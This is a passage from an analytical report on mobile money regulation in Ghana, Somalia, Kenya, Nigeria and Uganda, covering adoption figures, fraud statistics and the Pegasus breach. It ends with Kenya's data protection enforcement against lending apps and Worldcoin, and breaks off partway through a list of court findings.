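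In July 2015 the Bank of Ghana replaced the guidelines with two new sets, one for companies that issue electronic money and one for cash agents. The most important change allowed a telecoms company to take part fully through a wholly owned subsidiary. The company that paid for the cash agents could therefore also hold the licence and keep the profits, while the central bank could supervise a separate business with its own accounts.

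Ghana's results since the reform appear to show that it worked. The World Bank's *The Little Data Book on Financial Inclusion* (2025) reports that 78.3% of Ghanaian adults had a mobile money account in 2024, compared with 87.5% in Kenya. The share with an account of any kind rose from 29% in 2011 to 81% in 2024.

However, the boom began before the rules changed in 2015. According to Oxford Business Group's *Cash in hand*, Ghanaians made 36.8 million mobile money transactions in 2013 and 106.4 million in 2014, and their value rose from 2.4 billion cedis to 11.6 billion. (MyJoyOnline gives a value of 171 million cedis for 30 million transactions in 2012, which is probably wrong because it implies an average of less than 6 cedis, against about 65 the following year.) The 2008 guidelines were still in force during this growth. Companies may have invested because they knew the central bank was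 rewriting them, or MTN, by far the largest provider, may simply have persisted until enough people joined. The 2015 rules may then have sustained the growth.

Ghana's 2008 guidelines required systems that could connect with each other, but according to Carnegie Endowment (2022), mobile money networks became interoperable only ten years later, when the national payments company GhIPSS introduced the service in 2018. Meanwhile, the ban on exclusive partnerships had done little to spread customers across providers. MTN had about 4.8 million mobile money customers when the whole country had 5.42 million.

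### Somalia grows without a supervisor

Somalia's central bank had not issued a banknote since 1991, and the International Monetary Fund estimated that nearly all the shilling notes in circulation were counterfeit. People used US dollars for larger purchases, but dollar notes were awkward for small ones, such as a cup of tea. Mobile money solved both problems. By 2017, according to the World Bank's *Somalia Economic Update* (2018), about 73% of the population used it, including 72% of people in displacement camps, while only 15% had a bank account. Somalis made about 155 million transactions a month, worth $2.7 billion, more than a third of annual national income.

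Nobody supervised mobile money in Somalia. A 2012 law gave the central bank authority over banks and money transfer businesses, but not over mobile money. Providers did not have to keep customers' money in a trust or even in a bank account, and the World Bank warned that customers had no guarantee of getting cash back for their electronic balances. Each month people paid in more than they took out, and about two-thirds of users left money in their accounts. The companies therefore held a growing pool of customers' dollars, which they could legally put into risky investments or send abroad. The World Bank described this as a danger and did not report that any company had done it, but without regulatory returns or inspections it would have been hard for outsiders to know.

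Customers relied on reputation instead. In a survey that the World Bank cites, around four in ten businesses and individuals said they chose a financial institution mainly for its size and long history in their region. Only about one in eight gave a central bank licence as their main reason. Relying on reputation is sensible where licences mean little, but it favours companies that are already big, and the largest Somali networks did not connect with smaller ones.

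Officials knew about the gap. In 2015, advice published by the Global Forum on Migration and Development (GFMD) commented on proposed mobile money rules. By 2018 the World Bank's main fear was a "cliff-edge", in which sudden regulation would disrupt a service that people used to buy food. It recommended regulating in four stages: first the protection of customers' money, then the service itself and its cash agents, then complaints and privacy, and finally reporting.

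Central Bank of Somalia's *Mobile Money Regulations, 2019* (2019) did not proceed so gradually. They covered nearly everything at once:

- a provider needs a licence, renewed every year, and at least $2 million in capital;
- money in its bank accounts must always equal the electronic money it has issued, and it may not lend customers' money;
- cash agents may work for several providers, and the provider is liable for what they do on its behalf;
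- the central bank gets secure, real-time access to the provider's systems;
- breaches with no penalty of their own can cost up to $100,000 each.

Much of this resembles Kenya's 2014 regulations, though the maximum fine is considerably larger. The central bank appears to have had few people to enforce the rules, since an applicant swears that it has the required documents and the bank may check them after granting the licence. Real-time access is useful only if someone monitors the figures and can tell when they are wrong.

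The Central Bank of Somalia (2021) announced the first licence, for Hormuud Telecom, on 27 February 2021. Its later regulations, summarised in its *Mobile Money Regulations 2020 (Amended 2021)* (2025), kept the capital requirement and the full backing of balances. Licensing gave the central bank the authority to inspect providers but did not supply the inspectors. In 2022, Hiiraan Online's *Somalis changed the face of money transfers worldwide* still described the lack of regulation as one of the market's main problems and reported concerns that the armed group al-Shabaab used mobile money.

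### How far mobile money spread

The most recent Findex survey did not cover Somalia, so it does not allow a full comparison. The best common starting point is 2014, when all four countries took part.

| Share of adults | Kenya | Ghana | Nigeria | Somalia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile money account, 2014 | 58% | 10% or more | Under 10% | 37% |
| Account of any kind, 2024 | 90% | 81% | 63% | Not surveyed |
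| Made or received a digital payment, 2024 | 89% | 80% | 54% | Not surveyed |
| Owned a mobile phone, 2024 | 93% | 88% | 84% | Not surveyed |

The 2014 figures for Kenya and Somalia come from The East African's *Kenya tops list of banked population due to high mobile money uptake*. Those for Ghana and Nigeria follow from a World Bank (2015) list of countries where at least 10% of adults had mobile money accounts, which includes Ghana but not Nigeria. The 2024 figures come from the World Bank (2025).

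Somalia's figures of 37% in 2014 and 73% in 2017 come from different surveys, so they may not be directly comparable. Subscriptions grew by about 20% a year, and growth at that rate would have taken 37% to roughly 64%. By either estimate, about the same share of the population used mobile money in Somalia in 2017 as in Kenya.

Digital payments are a fairer basis than mobile money accounts for comparing Nigeria with Kenya. The Findex counts providers on an industry list, which includes some apps run by financial technology companies but generally leaves out digital wallets that work mainly as payment apps, according to the World Bank's *Digital Connectivity and Financial Inclusion in Arab Countries*. Even on digital payments, Nigeria was 35 percentage points behind Kenya in 2024. Phone ownership differed by only 9 points, so it does not explain much of the gap.

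### Permission with conditions is not absence of oversight

Mobile money grew in Somalia because regulators stayed out of the way. Kenya's central bank was more involved than some accounts suggest. It vetted M-Pesa before the launch and monitored it afterwards, and Safaricom knew that the bank could object at any point.

The difference mattered most to customers with money in their accounts. The trust account protected a Kenyan's money, while a Somali had only the company's promise. Both could buy groceries with their phones, and a survey would count both as users.

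Adoption figures are weak evidence of whether Kenya's conditions were strict enough. Kenya reached 87.5% adoption with a short letter and regular meetings, but Somalia reached 73% with neither, so high adoption does not show that customers were safe. Kenya's conditions protected customers in case something went wrong, and a survey of users cannot measure that protection.

### How much credit Kenya's approach deserves

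Nigeria and Ghana differed from Kenya in that they wrote rules early and those rules put banks ahead of telecoms companies. Ghana after 2015 helps to separate the effects of these two differences, because it had detailed rules but let telecoms companies lead, and its adoption came close to Kenya's. Written rules evidently need not stop mobile money from spreading. Who may run the service seems to matter more than whether the rules come before or after it, though telecoms leadership does not easily explain Ghana's boom in 2014 or Nigeria's growth under OPay and PalmPay.

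Market share is a serious rival explanation. Safaricom already dominated Kenya's phone market before M-Pesa, MTN had most of Ghana's mobile money users, and three conglomerates each served a different region of Somalia. In all three countries, a new customer could expect to reach most of the people they wanted to pay. Nigeria's phone customers were split among several national companies, so a letter of no objection there in 2007 might well have produced three or four smaller services that could not send money to each other.

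Demand for mobile money also differed. In Kenya it came largely from people sending money within the country. In Somalia, half of all transactions were transfers between people, and nearly a quarter were payments to shops. Remittances from abroad were worth about 23% of Somalia's national income, and roughly 40% of people depended on them, but they made up about 6% of the value of mobile money and under 1% of transactions. (Six per cent of mobile money's $2.7 billion a month is about $1.9 billion a year, more than the official estimate of $1.4 billion for all remittances, so at least one of these numbers must be rough.) The lack of usable banknotes probably mattered more than remittances, and no other country in the comparison had that problem.

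Somalis used mobile money despite weak supervision, while Nigeria's stronger central bank was able to hold telecoms companies back for years. A capable authority can enforce a mistaken rule as well as a good one. Supervisory capacity is valuable for protecting customers, which is where Somalia was weakest.

Kenya in 2007 and Ghana in 2008 had little experience from other countries to learn from. By the time Ghana rewrote its guidelines and Somalia wrote its first, they could borrow trust accounts, non-exclusive cash agents and complaint deadlines from countries that had already tried them. Kenya gained the most from learning by watching because so few other countries had tried mobile money. A country that started mobile money today would gain much less from waiting seven years to write its rules.

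These four countries differ in too many ways for us to work out what share of M-Pesa's growth came from the central bank's decisions. The comparison does show that mobile money can spread without a supervisor, and that it can also spread under detailed rules. Kenya's decision to let a telecoms company lead probably brought M-Pesa to people years sooner than rules like Ghana's would have. M-Pesa's later spread depended heavily on Safaricom's size and on Kenyans' need to send money home, which regulators elsewhere cannot copy.

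## Fraud on mobile money in Uganda, Ghana and Nigeria

A trust account protects customers' money from the company that holds it, but it does not help a customer who sends money to a fraudster or pays a cash agent more than the official fee. Regulators who let mobile money grow before writing rules relied on spotting such losses early, and some of these losses are much easier to spot than others.

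The simplest fraud is deception. A caller may claim to work for the phone company and persuade the customer to send money or reveal a PIN. In a SIM swap, a criminal gets the phone company to move the victim's number to a new SIM card, so that security codes go to the criminal. According to MyJoyOnline, the Bank of Ghana warned in its report on 2023 that these thieves target people who have linked their bank accounts to mobile money, because one stolen number can give access to both accounts. Cash agents can also charge more than the provider's tariff and keep the difference. A provider's own employees can steal, and criminals can get into its systems through another firm connected to it.

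| Kind of loss | Who usually loses | Who can see it | Whether the money comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | The customer, who approved the payment | The customer, and the provider only after a complaint | Rarely, once the fraudster has withdrawn the cash |
| SIM swap or account takeover | The customer, unless the provider accepts fault | The customer, whose phone stops working, and the phone company, which has a record of the new SIM | Sometimes, because the customer did not approve the payment |
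| Overcharging by cash agents | The customer, a little at a time | Hardly anyone, because the extra cash never enters the provider's records | Almost never |
| Theft by insiders or through connected firms | The company, if it honours customers' balances | The company, when its accounts stop matching | Seldom from the thief, though customers may be repaid by the company |

### The 2020 breach in Uganda

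On the evening of 1 October 2020, hackers broke into the systems of Pegasus Technologies, a Ugandan aggregator. Aggregators link banks, phone companies and money transfer services so that they do not all need separate connections to each other. 256 Business News' *At least UGX6 billion stolen in Pegasus mobile money hack*, which draws on a preliminary report to the victims, reports that the hackers loaded UGX 9 billion of transfers to mobile money accounts around the country. By the time anyone discovered the intrusion, on the afternoon of 3 October, UGX 6 billion (roughly US$1.6 million) had been withdrawn in cash.

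Reports differ on who lost the money and how much. A source close to the investigation told 256 Business News that Airtel, Stanbic Bank and Bank of Africa were hardest hit and that the effect on MTN, the largest mobile money provider, seemed minimal. But Technext's *MTN and Airtel Uganda suspend mobile money services after massive hack* (2020) cited unconfirmed reports that Airtel had lost over UGX 1.5 billion and MTN about twice as much. Commsrisk's *Ugandan Mobile Money Services Suspended Following Major Fraud* cited unconfirmed estimates of only several hundred thousand dollars in total. In a joint statement, the heads of MTN, Airtel and Stanbic acknowledged an incident at a third party but gave no details.

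The companies seem to have borne the direct loss. MTN Uganda said in *MTN clarifies on the incident related to it’s mobile money services* (2020) that the breach had affected transfers from banks to mobile wallets but not customers' balances. A false transfer can put electronic value in a wallet with no matching deposit in the trust account, and somebody then has to make up the difference. Large companies could afford to do so, but a small provider might have failed.

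Customers still lost the use of some services. The companies suspended transfers between bank accounts and wallets, and Quartz reported that transfers from MTN to Airtel and payments through Sendwave, a cross-border service, were also affected. MTN and Airtel together had about 90% of the mobile money market. Police arrested at least two suspects with links to Pegasus, so insiders may have been involved.

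Uganda's National Payment Systems Act came into force in September 2020, about a month before the breach, so it was not a response to the breach and had little time to prevent it. Until then, the Bank of Uganda had supervised mobile money, which began there in 2009, mainly through guidelines and through the banks that held customers' money. The Act gave the central bank the power to license payment companies, but the detailed regulations did not follow until 2021. Even then, a licence would help only if someone tested the security of the intermediary firms.

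MTN had already suffered a large theft by its own staff. CGAP's *Fraud in Uganda* reports that the company covered the whole loss, strengthened its internal controls and began working more closely with the central bank on monitoring. MTN's system also let senders see the recipient's name before paying, so fewer payments went to wrong numbers and the company's account for disputed sums held less money.

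### Overcharging in Ghana's villages

The best evidence on cash agents comes from the economist Francis Annan's *Misconduct and Reputation under Imperfect Information* (2023), which did not rely on reports of misconduct. In early 2019, researchers listed 333 cash agents and 1,921 nearby customers in 130 localities in eastern Ghana, and picked one agent at random in each locality. Local residents then posed as ordinary customers, made real deposits and withdrawals, opened accounts, and recorded what they paid.

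The cash agents overcharged on 22% of these transactions. When they did, the excess averaged 3.30 cedis, or 82% of the official fee.

Annan then randomly divided the localities into four groups:

- in 31, customers learned the official prices of common transactions;
- in 32, they received a free phone number for reporting misconduct;
- in 35, they received both;
- in 32, they received neither.

Researchers visited three times over two months and told the cash agents what their customers now knew. In a second round of test purchases, about 33 weeks into the study, overcharging was 21 percentage points (72%) lower in the localities that had received information than in the comparison group. These figures imply that the comparison group's rate was about 29% by then. Giving customers both kinds of information worked best, but each kind also worked alone.

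Other cash agents in the same localities, whom the researchers had not approached, cut their overcharging by about as much. Customers used mobile money more, and sales at the cash agents in the programme rose by 52%. Annan compares the original situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each cash agent gains by overcharging but all of them lose business when customers stop trusting them.

Annan's conclusion that customers thought too badly of cash agents is less convincing. Annan infers this from the gap between the 59% of customers who believed at the start that agents had overcharged them and the 22% of transactions that involved an overcharge. But a share of customers can't be compared directly with a share of transactions. If each visit carries a 22% chance of an overcharge, a customer who makes four visits has a 63% chance of at least one, so the customers may have been about right.

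The 22% also depends on which transactions the researchers tested. Cash agents overcharged mainly on those where they did most of the work, and real customers may make such transactions more or less often than the researchers did. Still, other studies found similar rates. Annan (2022), in *Gender and Financial Misconduct*, estimated that cash agents in Ghanaian villages overcharged on one transaction in four.

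A further experiment, *Randomized Entry* (Annan, 2024), tested the effect of competition. Annan worked with MTN and a bank-led provider to add one or three new cash agents in some of 136 localities, chosen at random, and none in the others. Existing cash agents who faced new competitors overcharged 35% less than those who did not, and the new agents overcharged 28% less than the existing ones around them. Annan puts the net reduction at 50%, but the 35% figure applies to customers who stay with the same cash agent. MTN had stopped appointing new cash agents at the time, which may have kept overcharging higher than necessary.

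Consumer surveys suggest that the problem varies widely between countries. In surveys by the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, which Annan cites, 42% of consumers in Nigeria and 33% in Uganda said that cash agents had overcharged them, against 3% in Kenya. Surveys can reveal losses that customers didn't report to a provider, but only if the customers noticed them. When Annan's team asked customers in Ghana for the official price of a transaction, they typically got it right 42% of the time, against 80% for cash agents.

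### What Ghana's fraud figures leave out

Ghana's official figures come from the companies themselves. In 2025 payment service providers, a group that includes mobile money companies, reported 24,124 fraud cases, according to Ghana News Agency's *Collective action key to tackling financial sector fraud* (2026). That was 54% more than in 2024, and the money at risk nearly doubled, from GH¢19 million to GH¢37 million. (Graphic Online's *75 Bank staff dismissed as fraud cases surge 48%* also gives rises of 98% in cases and 42% in value, which do not fit the underlying numbers.)

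The Bank of Ghana links the increase to fast growth in payments and to users with little experience of digital services. Mobile money payments rose by 56.8% in value in 2024. A similar rise in 2025 would be enough to explain the extra cases, but not all of the extra money at risk.

Banks reported only 472 cases, but these put GH¢57 million at risk (Nettey, 2026, *Ghana’s financial sector fraud cases rise 48% in 2025*). The average case was worth about GH¢121,000 at a bank and GH¢1,500 at a payment company. A supervisor that ranks cases by size would spend its time on the banks, although most of the victims are probably elsewhere.

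Ghana's central bank collects data on both attempted and successful fraud, according to Happy Ghana, a news site, so money "at risk" was not necessarily lost. It reports that banks and other deposit-taking institutions recovered GH¢3.7 million in 2025, or 5% of the money at risk.

These numbers largely leave out overcharging, which could easily be the bigger problem. By MyJoyOnline's figures, deposits and withdrawals made up about a fifth of Ghana's GH¢3.01 trillion in mobile money payments in 2024, or around GH¢626 billion. In Annan's comparison villages, overcharging cost customers about 0.7% of a typical transaction. Even a hundredth of that rate nationwide would be about GH¢44 million, more than double the amount payment companies reported as at risk that year. This calculation is rough, but it shows how much an official fraud report can miss when it depends on providers that cannot see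 the cash.

### Why Nigeria's losses halved

Nigeria's reported losses from digital payment fraud fell from 52.26 billion naira in 2024 to 25.85 billion in 2025. The central bank's annual report, quoted in Arise News' *CBN*, attributes the fall to "improvements in monitoring, BVN-NIN integration, and tighter controls". The BVN identifies a person across all their bank accounts, and the NIN is the national identity number. Linking them makes it harder to open an account under a false name.

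Most of the fall in losses is explained by a single theft in 2024 that did not recur, rather than by the new controls. Nairametrics' *Bank customers lose N134.48 billion to fraud in six years* (2026), citing the central bank's payments strategy, reports that one internal fraud accounted for 30 billion naira of the 2024 losses. Excluding that fraud, losses rose from 17.67 billion in 2023 to about 22 billion in 2024 and 25.85 billion in 2025. The 2025 rise was about 16%, although total losses roughly halved that year. ITEdgeNews' *Digital payment fraud losses in Nigeria drop 51% to ₦25.85bn in 2025* reports that the head of NIBSS, which runs Nigeria's interbank payments, put the fraud at 31.1 billion, which would make the rise 22%. The 2025 losses may also include unusually large cases.

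Attempted fraud also fell, from 86.36 billion naira to 37.57 billion, which could mean the controls deterred criminals. But fraudsters stole 69% of the money they tried to take in 2025, up from 61% in 2024. Better monitoring should have lowered that share, unless companies had stopped reporting many failed attempts.

Social engineering, which means tricking people into making payments or giving up their security details, was the largest problem. NIBSS attributes 47% of cases and 17.84 billion naira of losses to it, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). Better links between identity numbers do little to protect customers who are tricked into sending the money themselves.

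### Dividing fraud by payments

Fraud usually grows with a payment system, so regulators often divide losses by the value of payments. Ibemere, in *CBN Plans To Use AI To Tackle Fraud in Digital Payments*, puts Nigeria's electronic payments in 2025 at over 1.2 quadrillion naira. At that total, fraudsters took about 22 naira of every million paid.

The annual report gives a much larger total of 3.46 quadrillion naira, which lowers the rate to about 7.5 per million. The smaller total of 1.2 quadrillion probably covers only payments that pass through NIBSS. It would be plausible growth from the 1.07 quadrillion naira of instant payments that NIBSS recorded in 2024 (Akintaro, 2025).

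The choice matters because Nigeria's central bank wants fraud below 0.001% of transactions by 2028, according to *CBN Unveils Framework to Tackle ₦25.85 billion Digital Payments Fraud* (Eseaga, 2026). Measured by value, that is 10 naira in every million. Depending on the choice, Nigeria has either already met the target or has more than twice as much fraud as it allows.

Unreported fraud creates a further problem:

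true rate = reported losses ÷ (share of losses reported × value of payments)

Computers record nearly every payment, but a fraud enters the figures only if a customer or company reports it. The measured rate is therefore too low. If institutions report half of all losses, a measured rate of 22 naira per million means a true rate of about 43. Changes in reporting can also look like changes in fraud. If the share reported fell from 80% to 60% while fraud stayed the same, the measured rate would drop by a quarter.

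Something like this may be happening in Nigeria. The number of institutions reporting fraud fell from 45 in the second quarter of 2024 to 34 by the end of 2025, and the head of NIBSS complained that fraudsters had moved from one bank to another because nobody had reported them. If the 11 missing institutions were small, the national total may be nearly right. But the central bank said that payment companies with weak monitoring had suffered significant losses, and those companies are likely to report fraud poorly too.

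TechCabal's *Three of Nigeria’s biggest banks lost $1.56 million to fraud in 2025* lists almost 48,000 incidents at UBA, Access Bank and GTCO, equal to about 70% of the national count, but only 2.1 billion naira of losses, or 8% of the national total. The banks may define an incident more broadly than NIBSS does. If the definitions match, three careful banks report most of the incidents, while most of the losses occur at institutions that report far fewer.

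Banks and payment companies in Ghana must report each fraud when it happens and file a "nil return" for any month without one. The central bank can then distinguish a company with no fraud from one that failed to report, and a single clerk with a list of companies can do the check. The rule cannot reveal fraud that a company has missed or decided to hide.

None of the Nigerian ratios is a good guide to fraud on mobile money in particular. According to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2025), mobile money accounted for 20.7 trillion of the 317.2 trillion naira in electronic payments that NIBSS recorded in the first quarter of 2025, or under 7%. Fraud on mobile money could therefore double without visibly changing the national rate.

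### Which harms needed scale, and which safeguards came late

Some of these frauds became worthwhile only once mobile money was large. An aggregator is a good target when it connects most of a country's banks and wallets, as Pegasus did. A SIM swap yields more money once people have linked their savings to their phone numbers. When mobile money launched, a regulator could have imagined both frauds but would have struggled to judge how serious they would become.

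Fraud in Nigeria also shifted between channels in ways that would have been hard to predict. Fraud on card terminals rose by 276% in 2021, fraud at cash machines by more than 2,000% in 2022, and e-commerce fraud by 1,961% in 2023. Some of these increases probably started from small amounts. Even so, detailed rules written in 2020 might have focused on the wrong channel, which is a fair argument for watching a service before regulating it in detail.

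Overcharging and theft by staff are different because neither needs a large network. In the first month, a central bank could have sent a few people to buy mobile money and compared their receipts with the tariff. It could also have required providers to display prices and offer a free complaints number, the two measures that worked in Annan's experiment.

Several important safeguards came only after years of losses. Nigeria's instant payments began in 2011, but the central bank did not publish draft rules on refunds for people tricked into paying until November 2025. Nairametrics' *CBN proposes 48-hour reimbursement window after APP fraud investigations* (2025) reports that the draft would give institutions 14 working days to investigate and another 48 hours to pay. Customers would normally have to report the fraud within 72 hours. If neither the sending nor the receiving institution was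 at fault, they would split an eligible customer's refund equally, according to Techpoint Africa. Separate guidelines, which Mondaq dates to March 2026, let customers opt in to or out of instant payments.

Late safeguards can still work. Nigeria's move to chip-and-PIN cards virtually ended the copying of cash machine cards, according to the central bank. Together with a second security check on electronic banking, it also helped to reduce losses between 2014 and 2017 while payments grew. But criminals then turned to deceiving customers, and rules for refunding those customers were not drafted until late 2025. Because so little stolen money is recovered, victims in the meantime bore most of the losses themselves.

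## Data protection enforcement against Kenya's lending apps and Worldcoin

A mobile wallet provider can repay money that a fraudster steals, but personal data is harder to give back. Kenyan regulators faced this problem with phone lending apps and Worldcoin, which both grew before anyone was ready to supervise them. Worldcoin gave people cryptocurrency in return for a scan of their eyes.

### Loans on top of mobile money

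Lending by phone grew quickly in Kenya after November 2012, when Safaricom and a commercial bank launched M-Shwari, which offered small loans through M-Pesa. Demand was high. BFA Global's *Fintech Regulation in Kenya* (2021) cites World Bank figures showing that 64% of Kenyans over 15 had borrowed money in 2017, but only 19% from a financial institution. Companies such as Tala and Branch soon offered loans through smartphone apps. A customer installed the app, the company's software estimated whether they would repay, and the money arrived in their M-Pesa account within minutes.

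Many borrowers had no credit history, so lenders assessed them using data from their phones. The apps typically asked for permission to read text messages, call records, contacts and location. M-Pesa confirms every payment by text, so a lender with access to the messages had something close to a bank statement. When borrowers fell behind, some lenders also used the contact list to phone or text their relatives, friends and employers about the debt. Those people had never installed the app or agreed to give it their numbers.

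It was unclear which authority could stop this. M-Pesa had fallen outside the Banking Act because it did not lend its customers' money. The lending apps also fell outside the Act, because they lent their investors' money and did not take deposits.

In a January 2021 guide for start-ups, the consulting firm BFA Global and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance listed loans through online apps among the products that Kenya did not regulate. They blamed laws that applied to types of institution instead of activities. An app lender therefore had no supervisor, even when it made the same small phone loan as a supervised bank. The Competition Authority had ordered providers of digital financial services in 2016 to show customers the price before they paid, but it had the whole economy to police and little capacity left for digital finance.

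### The data law and the lending licence

Parliament passed the Data Protection Act in November 2019. It applied to almost anyone who handled personal data, regardless of the type of company, so in principle it closed the gap. The first data commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, took office a year later with an allocation of KSh 11 million (about US$100,000), according to The Standard's *Data Commissioner laments Sh11m budget*. Her office issued its first fine, against the phone maker Oppo, in December 2022, three years after the Act was passed.

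By then Parliament had also put digital lenders under the central bank, by amending the Central Bank of Kenya Act in December 2021. The change responded to what allAfrica's *Kenya* calls "widespread consumer complaints". Radio Generation's *Central Bank licenses 42 more digital credit providers* lists high costs, unethical debt collection and misuse of personal data among the public's concerns. The licensing rules of March 2022 banned lenders from using a borrower's phone contacts to chase late payments and gave existing lenders six months to apply for a licence.

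By the end of the six months, 288 lenders had applied for licences and the central bank had licensed 10, according to Central Banking's *Central Bank of Kenya orders digital credit firms to ‘cease and desist’*. The central bank ordered lenders that had not applied to stop operating. The order did not mention the 278 with applications pending, so applying appears to have been enough to stay in business. The authorities had again let firms operate before regulating them, but this time they already knew about the harm.

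Kenya had 195 licensed lenders in late 2025 and 227 in April 2026. By July 2026 it had 252, out of more than 800 applications since March 2022, according to the Central Bank of Kenya's *Licensing of Digital Credit Providers* (2026). Fewer than a third of applications had therefore led to a licence.

The central bank checks each lender's business model, its protection of customers and the fitness of its owners and managers. Slow checks may well be careful, but they do little for customers if lenders can keep operating while they wait for a decision.

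### What a fine costs a lender

The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner has fined few lenders. Its *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025), a self-nomination for an international prize, describes a penalty of KSh 2.975 million (about US$20,000) on a digital lender in September 2023. The office fined a school about KSh 4.5 million in the same batch of penalties. The form also links to a penalty notice against Whitepath, a lender that the office fined KSh 5 million earlier in 2023.

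The office describes KSh 5 million as the maximum fine. The wording of section 63 of the Act is weaker than that. For a company, the limit is KSh 5 million or 1% of the previous year's turnover, whichever is lower:

maximum fine = the smaller of KSh 5 million and (0.01 × annual turnover)

Kenyan law caps the fine for a single infringement at KSh 5 million or 1% of a company's turnover, whichever is lower. European data protection law has a similar pair of limits but applies the higher one. Once a company's turnover passes KSh 500 million, the maximum fine falls as a share of turnover as the company grows. A lender with a turnover of KSh 5 billion would lose at most 0.1% of it.

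Most of the lenders are private companies and do not publish accounts, but the formula can be used to estimate a lender's minimum turnover from its fine. If the office kept to the limit and counted one infringement, the lender it fined KSh 2.975 million had a turnover of at least KSh 297.5 million.

Smaller lenders face much smaller fines. By February 2026 licensed lenders had made 7.5 million loans worth KSh 133.5 billion, or about KSh 17,800 per loan, according to HapaKenya's *List of CBK licensed digital loan companies in Kenya April 2026* (2026). The total averages KSh 685 million for each of the 195 lenders licensed at the time. If a lender that had lent this amount earned a tenth of it in interest and fees in a year, its turnover would be about KSh 68 million and its maximum fine about KSh 685,000, the value of 38 average loans. The tenth is an assumption, but a different figure would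 not change the share of turnover at risk. A lender that collected even slightly more debt by shaming its borrowers could treat the fine as a business expense.

The office also seems to collect only a small share of the fines it imposes. Its accounts for the year to June 2025 record KSh 754,454 in fines and penalties, about a quarter of the one lender's fine. They show none for the previous year, when the office announced the three penalties of September 2023, which totalled KSh 9.375 million. Companies may have appealed, or paid into another government account.

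Compensation orders may matter more than fines to the people harmed, because they receive the money and the limit on fines does not apply. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner counted 134 compensation orders and 19 penalty notices up to the end of May 2025. By January 2026 the number of compensation orders had reached 184, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Losing a licence would hurt a lender far more than a fine or a compensation order, so the central bank probably has more influence over how lenders use data than the data office does.

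### About 100 staff and 2,071 complaints

The data office was tiny in 2020 but has since grown. The *Report of the Auditor-General on Office of the Data Protection Commissioner*, which includes the data office's own annual report, gives a budget of KSh 860.3 million (about US$6.7 million) for the year to June 2025, including KSh 50 million from registration fees. The office received 2,071 complaints that year and resolved 1,988. The other 83 arrived late in the year and were still under investigation.

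The auditors criticised the office for employing only two people with disabilities, about 2% of its workforce. That implies a staff of roughly 100 (between 80 and 133, allowing for rounding). With 100 employees, the office had about 21 complaints per employee.

Each investigator's workload depends on how many of the 100 people investigate complaints. If 25 did, each would have received about 83 complaints in the year. The law gives the office 90 days to deal with a complaint, so an investigator who used all of that time would have about 20 open at once. If only ten did, each would have received 207 and could have had about 50 open. The smaller workload is manageable when most complaints concern an unwanted text message, but neither leaves much time to take apart an app and see where it sends its data.

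The office spent KSh 42.1 million on investigations and enforcement, excluding salaries, or about KSh 20,000 per complaint. It spent KSh 149.3 million on advertising, printing and awareness campaigns, which may be justified because people who have never heard of the Act will not complain under it. But staff carried out only 45 audits and inspections in a year when the office registered 6,965 organisations that handle data. The target was 50, and the office attributed the shortfall partly to private companies that could not afford the auditors' fees.

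The office's high resolution rate says more about speed than about results. By the end of May 2025 it had resolved 7,497 of the 7,611 complaints it had ever received. Only 247 led to a formal decision, and 52 more to a settlement through mediation or a similar process. The remaining 96% ended in some other way. Some companies may have given in after a letter, and some people may have given up. (The annual report contradicts itself on penalties. Its text gives seven penalty notices for the year and its table gives 20, which is probably the total since the office opened.)

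The office plans to expand from seven regional offices to thirteen under a 2025 to 2029 strategy that would cost KSh 12.64 billion, according to *Kenya’s Plan to Tighten Data Protection Compliance Unveiled in ODPC’s 2025–2029 Strategy* (Gichana, 2025). That is about KSh 2.5 billion a year, three times its recent budget. The office expects a shortfall of KSh 3.675 billion, and its yearly income would have to double to cover even the rest. Government funding fell from KSh 857 million to KSh 810 million between 2024 and 2025. The office also struggles to keep its experts because private companies want to hire them.

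### Worldcoin carries on after an order to stop

In the Worldcoin case, the same office faced a well-funded foreign developer, Tools for Humanity, which has a US and a German company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded it. The project scanned people's irises with a device called the Orb to confirm that each account belonged to a different person, and gave them tokens of its cryptocurrency in return.

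Scans in Kenya began as early as 31 May 2021, according to CIPIT's *Kenya High Court’s Worldcoin Determination*, a commentary from a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. The data office found out in March 2022. The High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025) describes what happened next, mostly from the office's sworn evidence.

In June 2022 the companies' lawyers sent the office an impact assessment, a study of the risks to people's data that the Act requires before high-risk processing. The office was not satisfied, and on 23 June it told the US company to restrict its processing for 60 days or until it could give a clear legal basis. The company replied in July that it had stopped new scans but would keep its app running, because it considered the delay disproportionate. On 14 September its lawyers wrote that the company would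 go ahead with processing Kenyans' sensitive data. The next day, the office issued the German company a certificate of registration.

Registration mainly required company documents, proof of turnover and a fee, and the office processed the application while it was still arguing with the lawyers about the legal basis. The certificate therefore did not mean that the office had approved the project, but a member of the public could easily have taken it for approval.

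The June order was also badly worded. Sixty days from 23 June ended on 22 August, so the company could have argued that the restriction had already lapsed when its lawyers wrote. The court took a stricter view and said the companies had acted in "utter defiance" of the commissioner.

The office also registered the US company in April 2023. On 30 May it told both companies to immediately stop collecting iris and face scans. The companies disputed the office's reasoning in June and launched Worldcoin to the public in July. Within a week, more than 350,000 Kenyans had signed up, each in exchange for tokens worth about KSh 7,000 (US$50). They made up a quarter of the project's customers worldwide.

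At that price, the tokens for those 350,000 people were worth about KSh 2.45 billion. A fine of KSh 5 million would have added 0.2% to the cost. The office might not have been able to fine the German company at all, because the company's lawyers had told the office in September 2022 that it had no revenue yet. The Act caps fines at KSh 5 million or 1% of revenue, whichever is lower, so the cap for a company with no revenue is zero.

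The government suspended Worldcoin on 2 August 2023, and the data office opened an investigation. On 5 September the office cancelled both registrations. The suspension worked within days, after more than a year of letters had failed. The Orbs and their operators were in public places in Kenya, where officials could find them.

### Getting the scans deleted

Suspending Worldcoin did not deal with the scans it already held. According to a ruling published by Kenya Law (2024), the data office went to court to have them preserved while investigations continued. The companies objected that another case on similar issues was already under way.

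That other case led to the deletion order. Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation that litigates on the constitution, brought it with four other groups. They could not use the data office's complaints procedure, because it is open only to people whose own data is at stake. The High Court ruled largely in their favour on 5 May 2025, for several reasons:

- Worldcoin began collecting data before its companies had registered, and two of them, based in the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands, had never registered at all;
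- it had not carried out an adequate impact assessment;
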